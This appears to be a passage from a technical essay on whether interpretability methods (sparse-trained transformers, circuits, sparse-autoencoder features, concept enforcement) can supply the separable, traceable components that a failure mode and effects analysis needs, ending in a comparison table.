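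The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model chooses the matching mark. The main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so an analyst would have 32 more to check to find out what else could disturb them. That is a manageable number, and an ordinary transformer has no comparably small set of connections to check.

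The researchers used a second circuit to predict a failure before they observed it, which is what an FMEA is meant to do. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
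|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of misleading input on the complete model, and it made both mistakes. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. An analyst could enter the averaged signal as an item, "degraded output on long inputs" as the failure mode and the wrong closing bracket as the end effect. The analyst could derive this row from the diagram and the item's function. With the toxic persona feature, by contrast, researchers started from known bad behaviour and worked back to the feature.

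Understanding each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the three circuits were chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The parts of the bracket circuit also had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, mostly from neurons and attention channels that the simplified account leaves out. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

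A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. If this holds up, an analyst could list single weights as components and still fill in the function column for many of them.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect this approach never to be efficient enough for frontier models, but they hope interpretable models can reach the level of GPT-3, released in 2020. That would require scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which they have not managed without losing interpretability.

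Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate activations from one model to the other at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type. A similar test on the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. An analyst using such a pair would again be studying a second network that only approximates the first, with the same coverage problem as a dictionary. They suggest limiting the sparse model to a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving refusal or deception.

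### Assigning functions before training

Sparse training makes a network's parts easier to separate, but the analyst still has to infer what each part does after training. For the car industry, Schwalbe and Schels proposed in 2020 to specify some of the functions in advance. Their approach, concept enforcement and modularization for ISO 26262, would assign concepts that people understand to a network's internal representations. Engineers could then divide the network into modules at those points and verify the modules formally.

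Suppose a pedestrian detector must output "head", "arms" and "legs" at a middle layer, and its later layers must determine from these outputs whether a person is present. Engineers can then test the first half against a specification using labelled images, and a missed head counts as a failure regardless of what the later layers output. They could also verify the second half on every combination of middle-layer outputs. This would answer much of Salay and colleagues' objection that end-to-end networks have no separately specified units.

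The separation between the modules would depend on how they are connected. If the later layers can also read other activations, they can use information outside the listed concepts, and the coverage condition fails again. If they can read only the listed concepts, coverage holds, but the detector can't use a clue that nobody listed, such as a wheelchair. Engineers can probably write a useful list for pedestrians, but nobody has a comparable list for everything a chatbot needs to know to give safe advice.

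### How the candidates compare

The verdicts in the table apply at the scales researchers have tested, which range from single layers of large commercial models for learned features to small models for sparse training.

| Candidate item | Coverage | Identity | Function | Traceable effects | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Yes | Yes, within one trained network | Rarely clear | Measurable, but varies with the input | No, concepts share neurons |
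| Sparse-autoencoder features | No, a remainder is left | Only in a frozen dictionary | Inferred, sometimes well supported | End effect by experiment; route often unknown | Partly, but features interact |
| Circuits and attribution graphs | No, one task or prompt at a time | Partly; several circuits can fit one task | Clear for the task studied | Good for the next step, poor for the end effect | No, parts outside can compensate |
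| Weight components | Yes, with a remainder; token table left whole | Weak across seeds | Inferred; some do two jobs | Partly, in small models | Trained for, but a strong search breaks it |
| Sparse-trained networks | Yes, but explained only for a few tasks | Yes, within one trained network | Clear in the simplest circuits | Yes in small circuits, including a predicted failure | Better than in ordinary networks, but incomplete |
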